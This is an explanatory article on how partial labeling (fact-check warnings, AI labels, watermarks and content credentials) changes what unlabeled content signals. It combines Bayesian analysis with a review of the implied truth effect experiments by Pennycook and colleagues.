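# How partial labeling changes what unlabeled content signals

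## Warnings, AI labels, watermarks and credentials

Partial labeling means marking some items of a kind and leaving others unmarked. Most labeling of online content is partial. Fact-checkers review only some false stories, platforms recognize only some AI-generated pictures, and only some recent cameras sign the photographs they take. A label changes what people believe about the item that carries it, and it can also change what they believe about unlabeled items. Researchers studied this second effect first in fact-checking and later in AI-generated images.

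Suppose two of the ten posts in a social media feed carry a warning that fact-checkers found them false. A reader who trusts the fact-checkers will believe those two less. The lack of a warning on the other eight is harder to interpret. Those posts look the same as they would on a platform without warnings, but the reader now knows that fact-checkers work on this feed and have not flagged them. The fact-checkers may have reviewed all ten posts and found no problem with eight, or they may only have had time for two, and the reader can't tell which from the feed.

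Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, raised this problem about the "disputed" tags that Facebook began putting on some stories after the 2016 US election. They reasoned that making up a story is much easier than checking one, so fact-checkers will almost certainly tag only a small fraction of false stories. Most false stories will therefore be untagged, just like true ones.

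### Four kinds of mark

A fact-check warning means that somebody examined a claim and found it false or doubtful. Finding misleading posts usually takes professional fact-checkers, crowds of ordinary raters or machine-learning classifiers, according to the MIT policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023).

An AI label is a visible notice that someone made or altered the content with AI. It describes only how the content was made. Many platforms rely on the people who post to disclose their use of AI, but Wittenberg and colleagues point out that those who mean to deceive are the least likely to do so. Some notices on AI images also warn that the picture could mislead people. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call these warnings harm-based labels and call notices of AI use process-based labels. A harm-based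 label is closer to a fact-check warning, even when the picture came from a model.

A watermark here means a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model's output and that a detector can read afterwards, though the word also covers visible logos on pictures. It is meant to show only whether a particular model, or one of the same company's models, produced the item. One example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio and has its own watermark, textGrain, for text.

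A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and editing history, attached to the file. Most credentials follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Cameras attach credentials to photographs, and OpenAI attaches them to the images its models generate, so viewers have to read the record because the presence of a credential doesn't show that an image is a real photograph.

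People scrolling through a feed can see warnings and AI labels, but watermarks and credentials are meant for software to read. A platform that detects a watermark or credential may or may not add a visible label, and OpenAI warns its customers that these hidden signals do not replace visible notices. A picture can therefore carry a valid watermark and still look unmarked to everyone who sees it.

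### Truth and origin are different questions

Fact-check warnings are about whether content is true, while AI labels, watermarks and credentials are about where it came from. People easily confuse the two, partly because AI content is usually labeled out of worry about fakes.

A real photograph of a flooded street might be posted with a caption that gives the wrong city and year. The post is false, but the photograph warrants no AI label, contains no watermark and, if the camera signed it, carries a valid credential. A newspaper might also illustrate an accurate report on drought with an AI-generated picture of a dry riverbed. The picture warrants an AI label even though every claim in the report is true. In the MIT brief's examples, using AI to remove strangers from the background of a family photo hardly misleads anyone, while splicing old footage out of context with ordinary editing software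 can mislead a great many people.

The wording of a label affects whether people think about how content was made or whether it is misleading. Members of the same team surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China about common labeling terms. Respondents associated "AI-generated" with content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, however it was made. But they also said that either kind of label, even one about origin, would make them less confident that the events in a picture took place. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* points out that people may likewise take the absence of an AI label to mean that a picture is authentic, that the claim beside it is true, or both.

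The word "authentic" also causes confusion because it is used in two senses. C2PA calls a file authentic if software can verify that nobody has tampered with a set of facts about it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses "authentic" for content that truthfully represents real events, and "provenance" for the history of the file. A staged photograph with an intact credential is authentic in the first sense but not the second. Research on AI labels tends to use something like the second sense. For example, *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) treats an image as authentic to a viewer if the viewer thinks the events in it happened.

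### How software reads credentials and watermarks

C2PA's specification *Content Credentials* uses a photograph as an example. The camera first records a set of statements, called assertions, consisting of camera details, a thumbnail of the picture, and one or more cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one pixel changes the string. The camera lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key, and embeds everything in the image file. When someone later opens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program recomputes the hash to see whether the picture has changed and checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks whether the key's certificate traces back to C2PA's Trust List, which C2PA's *FAQs* describe as a list of the authorities that may issue certificates to approved products. If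 all the checks pass, the viewer learns that the picture has not changed since signing and that a recognized product signed it. The checks do not cover whether the scene was staged or the caption is wrong.

Even this modest result is not fully dependable. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved checking tools sometimes contradict each other about the same file. In one of their examples, Adam Horshack had shown how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, one tool still accepted the signature, a second rejected it, and neither reported the revocation. Removing a credential is much easier, since taking a screenshot is enough. C2PA's remedy is to pair the credential with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find a copy of the record if somebody stored one.

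Watermark detection is statistical. A language model writes by drawing each next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different likelihoods. OpenAI's textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of those likelihoods, which average out to the original, and a secret key determines which version the model draws from at each step. No single word reveals the watermark, but over a long passage, a detector with the same key can check whether the words follow the secret pattern more often than chance would produce. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes the output of such detectors as a p-value, which measures how improbable the observed pattern would be if the text had no watermark. Someone must then choose a cutoff, and one strict enough to avoid flagging nearly all unwatermarked writing will miss some watermarked writing. With the cutoff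 set to flag 1% of unwatermarked text by mistake, OpenAI's detector caught 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish, its best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, its worst, so most watermarked Romanian passages would have come back with no watermark found. OpenAI then strengthened the signal for the weaker languages.

Some detectors can also return an inconclusive result. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the image version of SynthID, this option makes it possible to control false alarms and successful detections at the same time. The public checker in Google's Gemini app therefore has three outcomes: detected, not detected and unclear. A result may be unclear if, for example, the picture is too plain to hold a signal.

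A "not detected" result needs the most careful interpretation. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains it as meaning that Google's AI did not create or edit the image. That explanation is too strong, because Google acknowledges later on the same help page that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI more carefully says that a negative result means only that its tool found no OpenAI signal in the file. Gemini's checker recognizes only the output of Google's own tools, although other companies have started using SynthID. Gemini should therefore report "not detected" for an OpenAI picture with an intact SynthID watermark, though the picture's credential, if it survived, could still reveal where it came from.

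### Coverage, and why a mark may be missing

Coverage is the share of items of a given kind that carry the mark meant for that kind. Suppose four posts in the feed of ten are false. Two of those four have warnings, so coverage is 50%. The six true posts don't count, because the warning is meant only for false posts.

Perceived coverage is the share of false posts that a viewer believes is marked. Viewers have to guess this share because they don't know that the feed contains four false posts, and their guesses can differ even though the actual coverage is the same for everyone. A viewer who thinks fact-checkers catch every false post will take all eight unmarked posts as true and be wrong about two of them. A viewer who thinks they catch one in fifty will learn almost nothing from a missing warning.

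Coverage also depends on which images are counted. OpenAI puts both a credential and a watermark on the images that people generate with ChatGPT, so coverage of those images starts out close to complete. Coverage of all the AI images in a feed is lower, because some come from models whose makers use no watermark or from models that people run on their own machines. Someone who hears that AI images now have watermarks could easily assume that nearly all the AI images in a feed have them.

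An item may lack a mark because someone checked it and it passed, because nobody checked it, because its maker does not use the mark, or because the mark was lost. OpenAI's list of explanations for a negative result gives examples of the last two. The content may be older than the signals or come from a product that does not add them. A website or an editing program may have stripped the metadata. Compression, cropping or other edits may have weakened the watermark, and an audio clip may be too short for detection.

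Only the first of the four reasons, that the item was checked and passed, justifies trusting the item more. A viewer usually cannot tell which reason applies.

The same difficulty arises outside social media. When an AI developer releases a new model, it often publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card), which describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Suppose a card includes results on whether the model can help with biological weapons and with hacking, but nothing on whether it deceives its users. The developer may have run that test and thought the result too dull to include, run it and withheld the result, or never run it at all. As with an unlabeled post, the reader can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike a fact-checker, though, the developer is writing about its own product and decides what to include.

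### Names for the effects

A label directly affects how much people believe the item that carries it. Labeling some items can also raise or lower belief in the unlabeled ones, an effect called spillover.

Pennycook and colleagues introduced the term "implied truth effect" for a rise in belief in unlabeled items because other items carry warnings. David Rand, one of the four authors, told MIT News that readers' inference "is actually perfectly rational", since an untagged story might have passed a check. The 2023 MIT brief, which Rand co-wrote, applied the idea to AI labels. It suggested that an "implied authenticity effect" might make unlabeled images seem more likely to be real, particularly where no parallel system vouches for content that people made without AI. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raises the same possibility under the name "implied un-manipulated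 effect".

Labels can also make people believe unlabeled content less. If some true stories carry a "verified" tag, or some real photographs carry a credential, people may begin to doubt those without one. This seems to have no settled name, but "reverse effect" is a plain description. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and explains that credentials are optional and that it does not want to create a second tier of less trusted media. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) share the worry in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, and call for research on display and media literacy so that legitimate media without provenance data does not lose its credibility.

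Susser and colleagues see a problem that better display would not solve: anyone can strip a credential from a file before posting it. A platform that wants to discourage this has to treat a missing credential as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all content, real and synthetic, starts out with one.

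## How much a missing label should change belief

A viewer can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, without knowing why a particular item is unmarked. The viewer needs only a starting belief and the rates at which genuine and false items go unmarked.

Suppose half of 100 posts are genuine and half are false, and fact-checkers put warnings on 30% of the false ones and none of the genuine ones. Fifteen posts get a warning. Of the other 85, 50 are genuine, so a reader who knows these rates should give an unmarked post a 50 in 85 chance of being genuine, or about 0.59. With no warnings, the figure would be 0.50. If the fact-checkers caught 90% of the false posts, only five false posts would be unmarked, and an unmarked post would have a 50 in 55 chance of being genuine, or about 0.91.

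Marks on genuine items have the opposite effect, lowering belief in unmarked items. Suppose there are no warnings, but 5% of genuine items carry a credential that vouches for them, such as a camera's signature. ("Credential" here excludes those on AI-generated images.) Belief in an unmarked item should then drop from 0.50 to 0.49, a change too small to notice. If 90% of genuine items had the credential, belief should drop to 0.09.

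One formula covers all of these cases. Let p be the chance, before looking for marks, that an item is genuine. Let c be the share of false items that carry a warning and k the share of genuine items that carry a credential. If nobody makes mistakes, belief in an unmarked item should be

p(1 − k) / [p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The numerator is the share of all items that are genuine and unmarked, and the denominator is the share of all items that are unmarked.

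The formula is easier to read in odds, meaning the chance that an item is genuine divided by the chance that it is false. A missing mark multiplies the odds by (1 − k)/(1 − c), whatever they were before. With warnings on 90% of false items and no credentials, the multiplier is 10, and a story that a reader would otherwise give a 10% chance of being genuine rises to 53%. With warnings on 30%, the multiplier is about 1.4 and the same story rises only to 14%, so the reader should still think it is probably false.

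When k equals c, the multiplier is 1 and the two effects cancel. If 90% of false items carry warnings and 90% of genuine items carry credentials, the few unmarked items contain the same mix of genuine and false as the whole feed, so belief in them should stay at 0.50. If a platform instead puts warnings on 30% of false items and credentials on only 5% of genuine ones, belief in an unmarked item should be 0.58, almost the same as with warnings alone.

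The cancelling condition is a case of a more general rule about missing evidence. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) argued that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong whenever somebody has looked for a sign that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear came by. It stops being evidence if a friend covers up any tracks that appear, because the snow would look the same either way. A website that strips the metadata from every upload has the same effect. No upload there shows a credential, so viewers can't infer anything from a missing one. A missing warning is also not evidence for someone whose app doesn't display warnings, because that person hasn't actually looked for one.

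### Marks on the wrong items

Some mistakes are already in the formula. If fact-checkers examine half of the false items and recognize 80% of those, then c is simply 0.4. Marks that land on the wrong items need terms of their own. Let f be the share of genuine items that get a warning by mistake, and g the share of false items that carry a credential, perhaps because somebody tricked a camera into signing a fake. If the two kinds of mark fall independently of each other, a missing mark multiplies the odds by

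(1 − k)(1 − f) / [(1 − c)(1 − g)]

Both kinds of error move the multiplier towards 1. If fact-checkers put warnings on 30% of false items, mistaken warnings on 10% of genuine items lower belief that an unmarked item is genuine from 0.59 to 0.56. If they flagged 30% of genuine items too, their warnings would be no better than random and belief would stay at 0.50. If 90% of genuine items carry credentials, fake credentials on 10% of false items raise belief that an unmarked item is genuine only from 0.09 to 0.10. So a missing label remains strong evidence despite a fair number of errors when coverage is high, but is weak evidence even without errors when coverage is low.

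Labeling errors change what readers should believe about marked items more than about unmarked ones. In the example with 100 posts, 30% coverage produces 15 correct warnings, and the 10% error rate adds five wrong ones. A quarter of the posts with warnings are then genuine, compared with none when there are no errors. Errors also shift the point where the two effects cancel. If both coverages are 50%, fact-checkers wrongly flag a tenth of genuine items, and nobody fakes a credential, the probability that an unmarked item is genuine is 0.47 instead of 0.50.

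### Readers who know the coverage

On average, partial warnings don't mislead a reader who knows the coverage. At 30% coverage, this reader assigns a belief of 0 to the 15 labeled posts and 0.59 to the 85 unlabeled ones. At 90% coverage, 45 posts get 0 and 55 get 0.91. In both cases, the average across all 100 posts is 0.50, which is the true share of genuine posts. Bayes' rule guarantees this match at any coverage, because lower belief in the labeled posts is offset by higher belief in the rest. A sensible reader should therefore show some implied truth effect.

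Warnings shift belief from false posts to genuine ones. The reader's summed belief in false posts, divided by the number of all posts, is 0.25 without warnings, because half the posts are false and the reader believes each at 0.50. It falls to 0.21 with 30% coverage and to 0.05 with 90%. Belief in genuine posts, measured the same way, rises by the same amounts, from 0.25 to 0.29 and then to 0.45.

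Warnings leave readers better informed overall, but they also raise the probability readers assign to each unflagged false post from 0.50 to 0.91. Someone falsely accused of a crime in an unflagged post is therefore worse off because of the warnings on other posts.

Warnings can also lead a well-informed reader to share more false posts, because sharing is all-or-nothing. Suppose a reader shares any post that is more than 55% likely to be genuine. Without warnings, each post has a 50% chance of being genuine, so the reader shares none. With warnings on 30% of the false posts, each of the 85 unmarked posts has a 59% chance of being genuine, so the reader shares them all, including 35 false ones.

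Changes in attention can lead to the same problem. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2024) models a platform whose users like to share true and interesting stories and know what share of the stories in circulation is true. Users can spot false stories by paying attention, but this takes effort. If fact-checkers flag some of the false stories and never flag a true one, users read the unflagged stories less closely.

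In the model, attention is proportional to the share of false stories without a flag, as long as the mix of stories stays fixed. Suppose users would be attentive 80% of the time if nothing had a flag, so that they miss 20% of false stories. Flagging 10% of false stories cuts attention to 72%. Users then miss 28% of the unflagged false stories, or 25% of all false stories. If half the false stories are flagged, 30% of all false stories get past both the fact-checkers and the users. More than 75% must be flagged before fewer false stories get through than with no flags. By the same arithmetic, flags always help if users would be attentive less than half the time without them.

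The full model also lets the mix of stories change as users share them, and Danenberg and Fudenberg again found that some flagging can leave more false stories in circulation than no flagging. The result depends on the model's parameter values and is theoretical, with no data on real users. Still, nobody in the model misjudges anything, so the result is an exception to the view that partial warnings do harm only when readers are wrong about coverage.

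### Readers who guess wrong

The damage from a wrong guess can be much larger. Suppose a reader assumes that fact-checkers catch 90% of false posts when they catch only 10%. The reader will give an unmarked post a 0.91 probability of being genuine, when the correct probability is 0.53. The reader's average belief across all posts, marked and unmarked, is 0.86, though only half of them are genuine. The total belief placed in false posts is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the platform had no warnings.

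Without warnings, the reader believes each false item at p. With them, the reader believes the unmarked fraction, 1 − c, at p/[1 − (1 − p)C], where c is true coverage and C is the coverage the reader assumes, and doesn't believe the rest. Warnings therefore raise total belief in false items, and are worse than nothing by this measure, when c is less than (1 − p)C. In a feed that is half false, this happens when true coverage is less than half of what the reader assumes. That means below 45% for a reader who assumes 90%, and below 10% for one who assumes 20%. In a feed where nine posts in ten are genuine, true coverage would have to be less than a tenth of the assumed figure, because the reader already believes most posts and warnings can't raise that belief much.

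Pennycook and colleagues raised a similar concern based on their experimental data. They estimated that warnings increase average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of them. They measured the effect with tags on half or three-quarters of the false headlines, then applied it to platforms with far fewer tags. That is reasonable only if readers don't notice how few tags there are, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may be smaller where people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

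Underestimating label coverage is also a mistake, because it makes readers trust unmarked posts too little. A reader who assumes 10% coverage when the truth is 90% gives an unmarked post a 0.53 probability of being genuine. The correct probability is 0.91, since 50 of the 55 unmarked posts are genuine. With credentials the effect is reversed, and underestimating coverage makes readers trust unmarked posts too much, as the table shows for a feed that is half false.

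| Mark | Coverage the reader assumes | True coverage | Reader's belief in an unmarked item | Correct belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.53 | Too much trust in false items |
| Warnings | 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.91 | Too little trust in genuine items |
| Credentials | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 | Too little trust in genuine items |
| Credentials | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 | Too much trust in false items |

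Overestimating how much genuine content is marked can do more harm than underestimating it. A reader who underestimates it still learns from the marks that are present, but learns less from missing ones. As long as the marks are accurate, this reader is no worse informed than on a platform without marks. Overestimating can leave a reader much worse informed than that. A reader who thinks 90% of genuine photographs have credentials, when only 10% do, assigns genuine photographs an average probability of 0.18 of being genuine, even counting the ones with credentials. The average would have been 0.50 if credentials had never been introduced.

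Readers are likely to misjudge how much a missing warning should change their beliefs. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses Bayes' rule to conclude that an absence should count for more the less a person expected it. But readers base their expectations of fact-checkers on the warnings they have seen, and they can learn little from those about the false posts that have none.

Coverage also differs between kinds of story. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to add its "disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Coverage is therefore close to zero for stories a few hours old, even if Facebook eventually tags most hoaxes. Fact-checkers also tend to reserve the tags for outright fabrications, so a heavily slanted account of a real event will almost never have one. A reader who estimates coverage from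 old, blatant hoaxes will trust untagged stories too much when they are new or slanted.

Coverage can also fall without any visible change in the checking. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, applied the warnings-only version of the formula to AI-written documents that pass a partial check. A reviewer picks five claims at random and passes the document if all five hold up. Half of the documents are reliable, and each of the others contains two false claims. When documents have 10 claims each, 22% of the unreliable ones pass, and a document that passes has a 0.82 chance of being reliable. When they have 80 claims each, 88% of the unreliable ones pass, and that chance falls to 0.53.

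In the same comparison, the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%. Someone who saw only the pass rate might conclude that quality had improved. To keep the chance at 0.8 or above, the reviewer would need to check five claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak built their documents from claims they already knew to be true or false and assumed a reviewer who never errs, so their simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't test how people interpret a pass.

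People may also apply the rule too weakly even when they estimate coverage correctly. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), an analysis of AI credibility indicators on social media, mentions conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires, among the known departures from the rule. The paper works with the logarithm of the odds, so that each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount. On this scale, a reader who knows that coverage is 90% but makes only half the adjustment ends up at 0.76 instead of 0.91. Someone who made the full adjustment but thought coverage was 68% would also end up at 0.76, so conservatism has the same effect as underestimating coverage. It would also reduce the error for readers who overestimate coverage.

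### The 2020 model

Pennycook and colleagues used the same reasoning when they proposed the implied truth effect. Their paper summarizes a formal model, which its supplement sets out in full. A reader in the model has a prior belief that a headline is true, a belief about the chance that fact-checkers have checked it, and a belief about the chance that they got it wrong if they did. The model yields three predictions:

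- A warning lowers belief in the headline that carries it.
- The lack of a warning raises belief in a headline.
- If fact-checkers also put a verification tag on headlines they find true, the lack of a tag no longer raises belief at all.

To connect this with the formula above, let s be the chance that fact-checkers have checked a headline and e the chance that they misjudge a headline they check. They put warnings on s(1 − e) of the false headlines and se of the true ones. A missing warning multiplies the odds that a headline is true by (1 − se)/[1 − s(1 − e)]. If the reader thinks that fact-checkers have checked half of all headlines and misjudge a tenth of those, belief in a headline without a warning rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

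According to the paper, belief moves in the predicted directions whatever the reader's prior and beliefs about checking and errors. In the notation here, the multiplier is above 1 as long as the reader thinks some checking goes on and fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. But it can be very close to 1. A reader who thinks fact-checkers check 2% of headlines should raise their belief from 0.50 to about 0.505.

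This may be why Pennycook and colleagues changed their wording. In an earlier abstract, they called the implied truth effect "the necessary consequence" of Bayesian updating, while in the published one they wrote that updating "can lead to" it. Both wordings are defensible, because a rational reader who trusts the fact-checkers has to believe unlabeled content a little more, but the increase may be far too small for an experiment to detect.

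The prediction about verification tags assumes that fact-checkers check true and false headlines at the same rate, s. When both kinds of tag are in use, every checked headline gets one or the other, rightly or wrongly, and only unchecked headlines stay blank. A share 1 − s of the true headlines and the same share of the false ones are therefore blank, so the multiplier is 1. Without errors, this is the case where k equals c. The paper's summary uses a single probability of checking for all headlines, which makes the rates equal by construction. The experiment that tested the prediction also made them equal, with tags on 12 of the 16 true headlines and 12 of the 16 false ones.

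Fact-checkers on a real platform have good reason to check suspicious stories first. Suppose they check half of the false stories and a tenth of the true ones, make no errors, and tag everything they check. A blank story is then one that nobody checked, which is itself some evidence that it is true, so belief in it should rise from 0.50 to 0.64. Warnings alone would have raised it to 0.67, so the verification tags remove very little of the implied truth effect. The imbalance could also run the other way, for instance if publishers of true stories ask for verification and hoaxers avoid it. If fact-checkers check half of the true stories and a tenth of the false ones, belief in a blank story should fall to 0.36.

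## Warning tags on some false headlines

The main evidence for the implied truth effect comes from two online experiments that Pennycook and colleagues ran in 2017 and 2019. In both, some people saw a list of headlines with no tags, and others saw the same kind of list with tags on some of the false ones. An untagged false headline looked the same to both groups, so any average difference in how they treated it had to come from the tags on other headlines.

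### Study 1: belief

The first experiment had 5,271 American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each rated 24 political headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and twelve were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed. In the treatment group, six of the twelve false headlines carried Facebook's notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The researchers varied which six, so the same headline was tagged for some participants and not for others.

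Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the treatment group, they averaged 0.187 with a tag and 0.229 without one. True headlines, which never had a tag, averaged 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the treatment group.

The tags changed ratings only slightly. Pooling true and false headlines, the researchers estimated that the tags raised ratings of untagged headlines by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The tags lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032, about three times as much. The researchers had preregistered a simpler analysis that averaged each participant's ratings first, but dropped it after learning that it could introduce bias. Both analyses led to the same conclusions.

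The tags lowered belief in politically welcome false headlines about twice as much as in unwelcome ones, even though some earlier research had suggested that correcting a welcome falsehood could make people believe it more. The implied truth effect did not differ significantly between welcome and unwelcome headlines.

The formula for labeling errors shows what opinion of the fact-checkers these averages imply. If ratings are read as probabilities, which they only roughly are, a tag multiplied the odds that a false headline was true by 0.82 and a missing tag multiplied them by 1.05. A reader would make both adjustments if they thought fact-checkers tag 22% of false headlines and 18% of true ones, which is hardly better than tagging at random. Few people can have held exactly that view. More likely, the average mixes participants who took the tags seriously with others who never noticed them.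 Pennycook and colleagues suspected this because Facebook's tag was easy to miss and some written answers suggested that people had missed or misunderstood it.

The researchers asked some of the treatment group how they had interpreted the untagged headlines. Only about half chose the cautious answer, "not yet checked". Another 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headlines, and 28.3% gave some other answer.

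### Study 2: sharing, and stamps on true headlines

The second experiment, in February 2019, asked 1,568 participants about sharing instead of accuracy. All of them had social media accounts and said they would be willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. The warning changed from a faint "disputed" notice to the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture.

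Participants read in the instructions beforehand that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. The group that saw only warnings also read that headlines without a stamp were either unchecked or found to be true. Participants therefore had good information about coverage, which social media users almost never have.

A third group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. For this group, a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing. The last two rows combine stamped and unstamped headlines in the proportions each group saw.

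| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only warnings were used, willingness to share false headlines without a stamp rose by 6.4 percentage points. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 3.6 points, although none were marked as true. In the third group, a "TRUE" stamp added 5.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the increase for unstamped headlines in a feed with warnings.

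Adding the "TRUE" stamps reversed the implied truth effect in the same experiment, with the same headlines. Sharing of unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, below the control figure, and sharing of unstamped true headlines fell by more than five points.

The formal model had predicted only a return to the control level, because the third group's eight unstamped headlines were half true and half false, like the full list. Pennycook and colleagues took the extra drop as a sign that sharing depends on more than belief. For example, people might worry about looking careless if they share an unverified headline when verified ones are available. The experiment measured only sharing, so it cannot show whether the "TRUE" stamps also made people believe unstamped headlines less.

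After the task, participants said what they thought a missing stamp meant. In the warnings-only group, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group with both stamps. That second group had been told that unstamped headlines were unchecked, so some people evidently misread or forgot the instructions. Using only warnings added roughly 22 points to that baseline.

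The question was also a poor fit for the warnings-only group. The correct answer was that some unstamped headlines had passed a check and others had never been checked, but the choices were "unchecked", "checked and verified" and a box for anything else. Only 6.3% wrote in the box that it could be either. The 38.3% may therefore include people who understood the system and picked the closer of two incomplete answers.

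### How much of the inference was wrong

People who trusted untagged headlines more were partly right. In Study 1, tagging six false headlines left 12 true and six false ones untagged, so 67% of the untagged headlines were true, compared with 50% of the whole list. In Study 2, the warnings-only group saw 20 headlines without a stamp, of which 16 (80%) were true. According to the instructions, 12 of those 20 had been checked and had passed, so even the description "checked and verified" was correct for most of them.

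Participants could tell the four untagged false headlines from the 16 true ones only by judging the headlines themselves, and they mistakenly gave the false ones some of the credit that the true ones deserved. In Study 2, the untagged false headlines gained more than the true ones, 6.4 points against 3.6.

Still, the warnings did more good than harm at the share of false headlines the researchers chose to tag. In Study 1, average belief in all false headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.208, while belief in true ones rose. In Study 2, the warnings cut sharing of false headlines by almost nine points overall. The balance could be worse on platforms, where fact-checkers reach a much smaller share of false stories.

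### The break-even coverage

Suppose that each tagged false headline loses a fixed amount of belief and each untagged one gains a fixed amount. At coverage c, average belief in false headlines changes by

(1 − c) × gain − c × loss

The average change in belief in false headlines is zero when the share tagged, c, equals gain / (gain + loss), where gain is the average rise in belief for untagged false headlines and loss is the average fall for tagged ones. Below that share, the many small gains outweigh the few larger losses, and the tags raise average belief in falsehoods.

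In Study 1 the gain was 0.009 and the loss 0.033, so the break-even coverage is about 21%. In Study 2 the gain was 6.4 points and the loss 13.7, so the break-even coverage is 32%. Pennycook and colleagues put it at one-third, which matches Study 2 but is too high for Study 1. The one-third figure also doesn't follow from their remark that the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the warning effect, because a gain one-third the size of the loss would put the break-even coverage at one-quarter.

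None of these figures is precise. Combining opposite ends of the confidence intervals from Study 1's pooled estimates gives thresholds from 8% to 58%. Those combinations are extreme, but they show that "one-third" is a weak basis for deciding whether a platform's fact-checkers catch enough false headlines.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the gain is fixed, since people may read less into a missing tag when they know tags are rare. Suppose the gain shrinks in proportion to coverage, so that Study 1's 0.009 at 50% coverage becomes 0.0018 at 10%. Tags at 10% coverage would then lower average belief in false headlines by 0.0017, rather than raise it by 0.0048 as they would with a fixed gain.

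Under the proportional assumption, tags help at any coverage, so neither study has a break-even point. Bayes' rule predicts an even faster decline for a reader who knows the coverage. The one-third threshold therefore applies only to readers who keep drawing the same conclusion from a missing tag even as tags become rare. People might do that if, for example, they have heard that Facebook works with fact-checkers but don't know how few stories the fact-checkers review. Study 2 can't show whether people do this, because all its participants were told the coverage.

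The threshold also doesn't account for true headlines. Belief in them rose too when tags were missing, which is a benefit. One way to include this benefit is to ask when tags would narrow the gap between average belief in true headlines and average belief in false ones. With Study 1's figures, they never would, because belief rose slightly more for untagged true headlines than for untagged false ones. With Study 2's figures, they would do so only below 14% coverage. Both calculations make the pessimistic assumption that the gains stay fixed. Someone who cares mainly about a particular harmful rumor would be right to look only at the false headlines.

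### Later experiments

An experiment with a similar design did not find a significant effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, showed nine headlines, three true and six false, to people on Mechanical Turk in May 2017. In some groups, four of the six false headlines carried a tag reading either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact, another fact-checking site. On a scale from 1 to 4, "Disputed" lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.24 and "Rated false" by 0.34, compared with only about 0.10 in Pennycook and colleagues' Study 1.

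The two untagged false headlines gained 0.02 when the tags on other headlines read "Disputed" and 0.04 when they read "Rated false". Neither these gains nor those for true headlines were statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the implied truth effect, because an early draft of Pennycook and colleagues' paper had estimated the effect at only 0.03 on this scale, and Clayton and colleagues say their study lacked the precision to detect something so small. They had roughly 400 people in each group, while Study 1 split more than 5,000 between two groups.

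Their result is more useful for estimating the break-even coverage than for establishing whether the effect exists. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that tags would do more good than harm once they covered 8% of false headlines with "Disputed" or 11% with "Rated false". These thresholds are low because the tags reduced belief much more than in Study 1. The reduction may have been larger because participants had already rated a series of political statements for accuracy and knew what the researchers were interested in. People scrolling through a feed are presumably less alert. The estimates are again very uncertain, and the threshold would be about 31% at the top of the confidence interval for "Disputed".

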